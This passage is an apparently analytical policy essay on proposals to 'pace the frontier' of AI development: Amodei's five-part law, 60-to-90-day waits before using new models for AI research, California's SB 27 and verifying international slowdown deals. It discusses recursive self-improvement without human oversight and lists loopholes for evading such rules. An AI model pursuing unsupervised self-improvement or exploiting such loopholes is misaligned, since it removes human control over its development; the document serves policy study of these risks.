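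The letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July, signed by 1,224 employees of leading AI companies. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories want the means to slow down later and are not asking to slow down now.

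The letter asks governments to act because no single company can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asks the companies to immediately negotiate a framework among themselves, with independent verification, because AI may advance faster than governments can respond. It describes this as a supplement to government action.

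Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in the autumn. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five parts:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
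2. Government agencies, or third parties they license, test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. After training a significantly more capable model, a company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
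5. An agency paces the frontier by stopping models that reach certain capabilities before their safety and security have caught up.

Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026) argues that the second and fifth parts together nearly amount to a licence to train. They would also need the most new infrastructure. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had criticised an OpenAI proposal for leaving largely undeveloped the measurements, thresholds and assessors on which everything else depended. Amodei's capability thresholds need the same things.

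In September Amodei had also suggested capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. Parekh explains that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) prefers the cap. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block models, but expects disputes over judgement calls because nobody can yet measure these risks well. Anthropic's trouble deciding whether it had crossed its own threshold supports that concern. A cap avoids such judgement calls but slows careful and careless companies equally.

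David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry is shaping regulation to serve itself, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge has some basis. Rich companies can absorb the cost of testing more easily than new rivals can, and the Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI had specified how state laws would be overridden in far more detail than how the safety system would work. But Amodei's version gives up two benefits that companies usually seek from regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting states to remain free to go further in most areas, and as saying that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. Limiting the rules to the largest developers would weaken the charge further.

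A government could also use the power to block training to help a favoured company, an abuse that Chan and colleagues warned about. The concern is practical because the US government had already shown in the summer how quickly it could restrain a developer. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. A fixed wait is harder to abuse than case-by-case blocking because every company waits the same number of days, although the agency would still have some discretion if it could extend the wait.

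### How much time a 60-to-90-day wait would buy

Amodei calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". In Ord's terms, it sets a minimum generation time, no matter how fast research becomes.

The table compares three waits with the current doubling time of time horizons (3.6 months) and with a 30-day doubling time, which an explosion might bring. The last column assumes the wait is the only delay.

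| Wait | Growth in horizons during the wait, at today's pace | Growth if horizons double every 30 days | Most generations possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 26 |
| 60 days | 1.5 times | 4 times | 6 |
| 90 days | 1.8 times | 8 times | 4 |

At today's pace, even the longest of these waits is shorter than one doubling, so companies would do research with models only slightly behind their best. The wait matters more as progress accelerates. If every generation doubled algorithmic efficiency, a 90-day wait would limit growth to about 17-fold a year and a 60-day wait to about 70-fold. A 14-day wait would allow growth of about 70 million-fold, so it would hardly limit an explosion. Larger gains per generation would raise all three figures.

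In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of take-off. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each generation, but research continues in the meantime with models already in use, which limits the total delay. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might provide "an extra year or two".

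Lifland's estimates are similar, but they come from the same group's model, so the two analyses don't confirm each other. In Lifland's analysis, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays full automation of AI R&D by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland generously assumed that the wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

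The extra months could be useful if people had something specific to do with them. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks (77 days), so a similar assessment would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. A safeguard that takes 18 months would not fit within either wait or the total delay that either produces.

Anthropic has adopted only the 14-day version, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents the gap between this version and Amodei's recommendation as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

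The company also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei considers that very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland's model estimates that it delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. But the estimate doesn't include the benefit of security work done during the delay. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and The Straits Times reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

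OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day as Amodei. Parekh reports that they called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, which the companies would raise only as safeguards were shown to work. According to Parekh, they also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. They did not propose a waiting period or any enforcement.

### Deciding which research counts

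Any rule against runaway self-improvement has to allow ordinary engineering. Amodei describes a spectrum, at one end of which companies have for years used AI to write code that filters training data or to speed up the arithmetic on their chips. At the other end, an AI system would build its successor, which would build the next, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks that AI may soon be able to do this and that no company should allow it.

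Jackson wrote *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* for the Institute for Security and Technology, which has started a programme on governing self-improving AI. Jackson aims to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and to identify which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Focusing on configurations is sensible because a model that suggests code to an engineer poses different risks from the same model when it chooses experiments, runs them and changes a successor's training without review. A threshold based only on the model's test scores would treat both uses alike.

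A waiting period partly avoids this problem, since it depends on a model's age and not on how much of the research the model does. But Amodei's version applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and someone has to define that threshold. If the rule covered only models at least 20% better than the last one, a company could make four 19% improvements in a row and double its capabilities without waiting.

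California legislators tried to write such definitions in SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, introduced on 8 December. The bill would make companies wait before using a new model to automate research, and would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers spend on frontier AI R&D. During the wait, a company could still test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety work. The bill leaves the length of the wait and the level of the cap blank.

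Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill, and advised one of its sponsors, but they list several ways round it:

- It exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ computing operations. Better algorithms may already make a new model below that line more useful for research than the older, larger models the wait would allow.
- Each developer chooses how to measure its own computing operations, so it could choose the method that makes its research share look smallest.
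- A start-up could do AI R&D with a new model immediately, and its results might find their way back to the developer.

The timing is just as difficult. The cap and the wait would begin on 1 April 2027, which is very fast for legislation. Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman AI researcher is now May 2027, and the other authors' medians are later that year. Independent checks of how companies divide their computing power would not begin until October 2028. If those forecasts are roughly right, the state would have to take the companies' word for how they divide it during the period the bill is meant to control.

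### Checking an agreement between countries

A limit that binds only American companies reduces their lead over China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese developers did not wait too, the 126-day delay caused by a 60-day wait would use up between a third and two-thirds of it.

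Amodei thinks the United States has time for reasonable precautions and can protect its lead by restricting chip exports, though he also wants international coordination. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. They disagree mainly about how quickly researchers could learn to make superintelligence safe, and neither has a measurement of this comparable to METR's time horizons.

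A deal needs verification, and compliance is unusually hard to verify in AI. As the trade site EM360Tech explains, training runs are harder to detect than missile silos because the same chips and data centres also do ordinary AI work. Some rules are easier to check than others. An inspector could check a limit on the number of chips by counting them. To check a cap on research computing, the inspector would have to know what each job was for. To check a waiting period, the inspector would have to know which model had helped to write the research code. A waiting period is therefore one of the hardest rules for a foreign government to check, even though it is one of the simplest for a company to adopt.

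Faster growth also leaves less time to detect cheating. If one country broke an agreement for six months before anyone noticed, its models' time horizons would grow about threefold at today's doubling time. If horizons doubled every month, they would grow 64-fold, and the agreement might no longer matter by the time the other side responded. Countries therefore need inspection methods that they have already tested and trust, because they can't develop them once progress is that fast.

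Chan and colleagues recommend funding research on verification now, increasing oversight of data centres and preparing ways to pause particular research workloads. They also suggest that countries share incident reports, agree to report early warnings, and run war games that simulate an explosion. Amodei welcomed the White House's first step towards an incident hotline with China, although a hotline does not provide verification.

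*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's preferred deal, an international slowdown that would postpone superintelligence until 2040. To reach it, Lifland says, the group would have the United States pause AI R&D as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China's leaders were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

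This plan has a clear fallback, but its first step would use up part of a short lead before anyone knows whether China will agree. Verification would also have to keep improving for more than a decade. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a training run that once needed a huge data centre would need about 1/60,000 of the computation after ten years, and a secret project would be much easier to hide. A long agreement therefore has to slow research on algorithms as well as limit large training runs.

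### Whether slowing down is enough

Some critics think that no form of pacing is enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström first likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h, then changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. On this view, the only safe course is to stop. The comparison is persuasive if the edge is close and cannot be seen, but weaker if slowing down gives safety research time to reveal the dangers ahead, as Amodei expects.

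Amodei rejects stopping as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the world would lose the benefits. The size of that loss depends heavily on the length of the delay. About 170,000 people die each day, so about 21 million would die during a 126-day delay and roughly 800 million during a delay until 2040. If advanced AI could have prevented all those deaths, and if only people alive today count, the 126-day delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of human extinction by about a quarter of a percentage point. A delay until 2040 would have to reduce it by about ten points. These thresholds are upper limits, because both assumptions make delay harder to justify.
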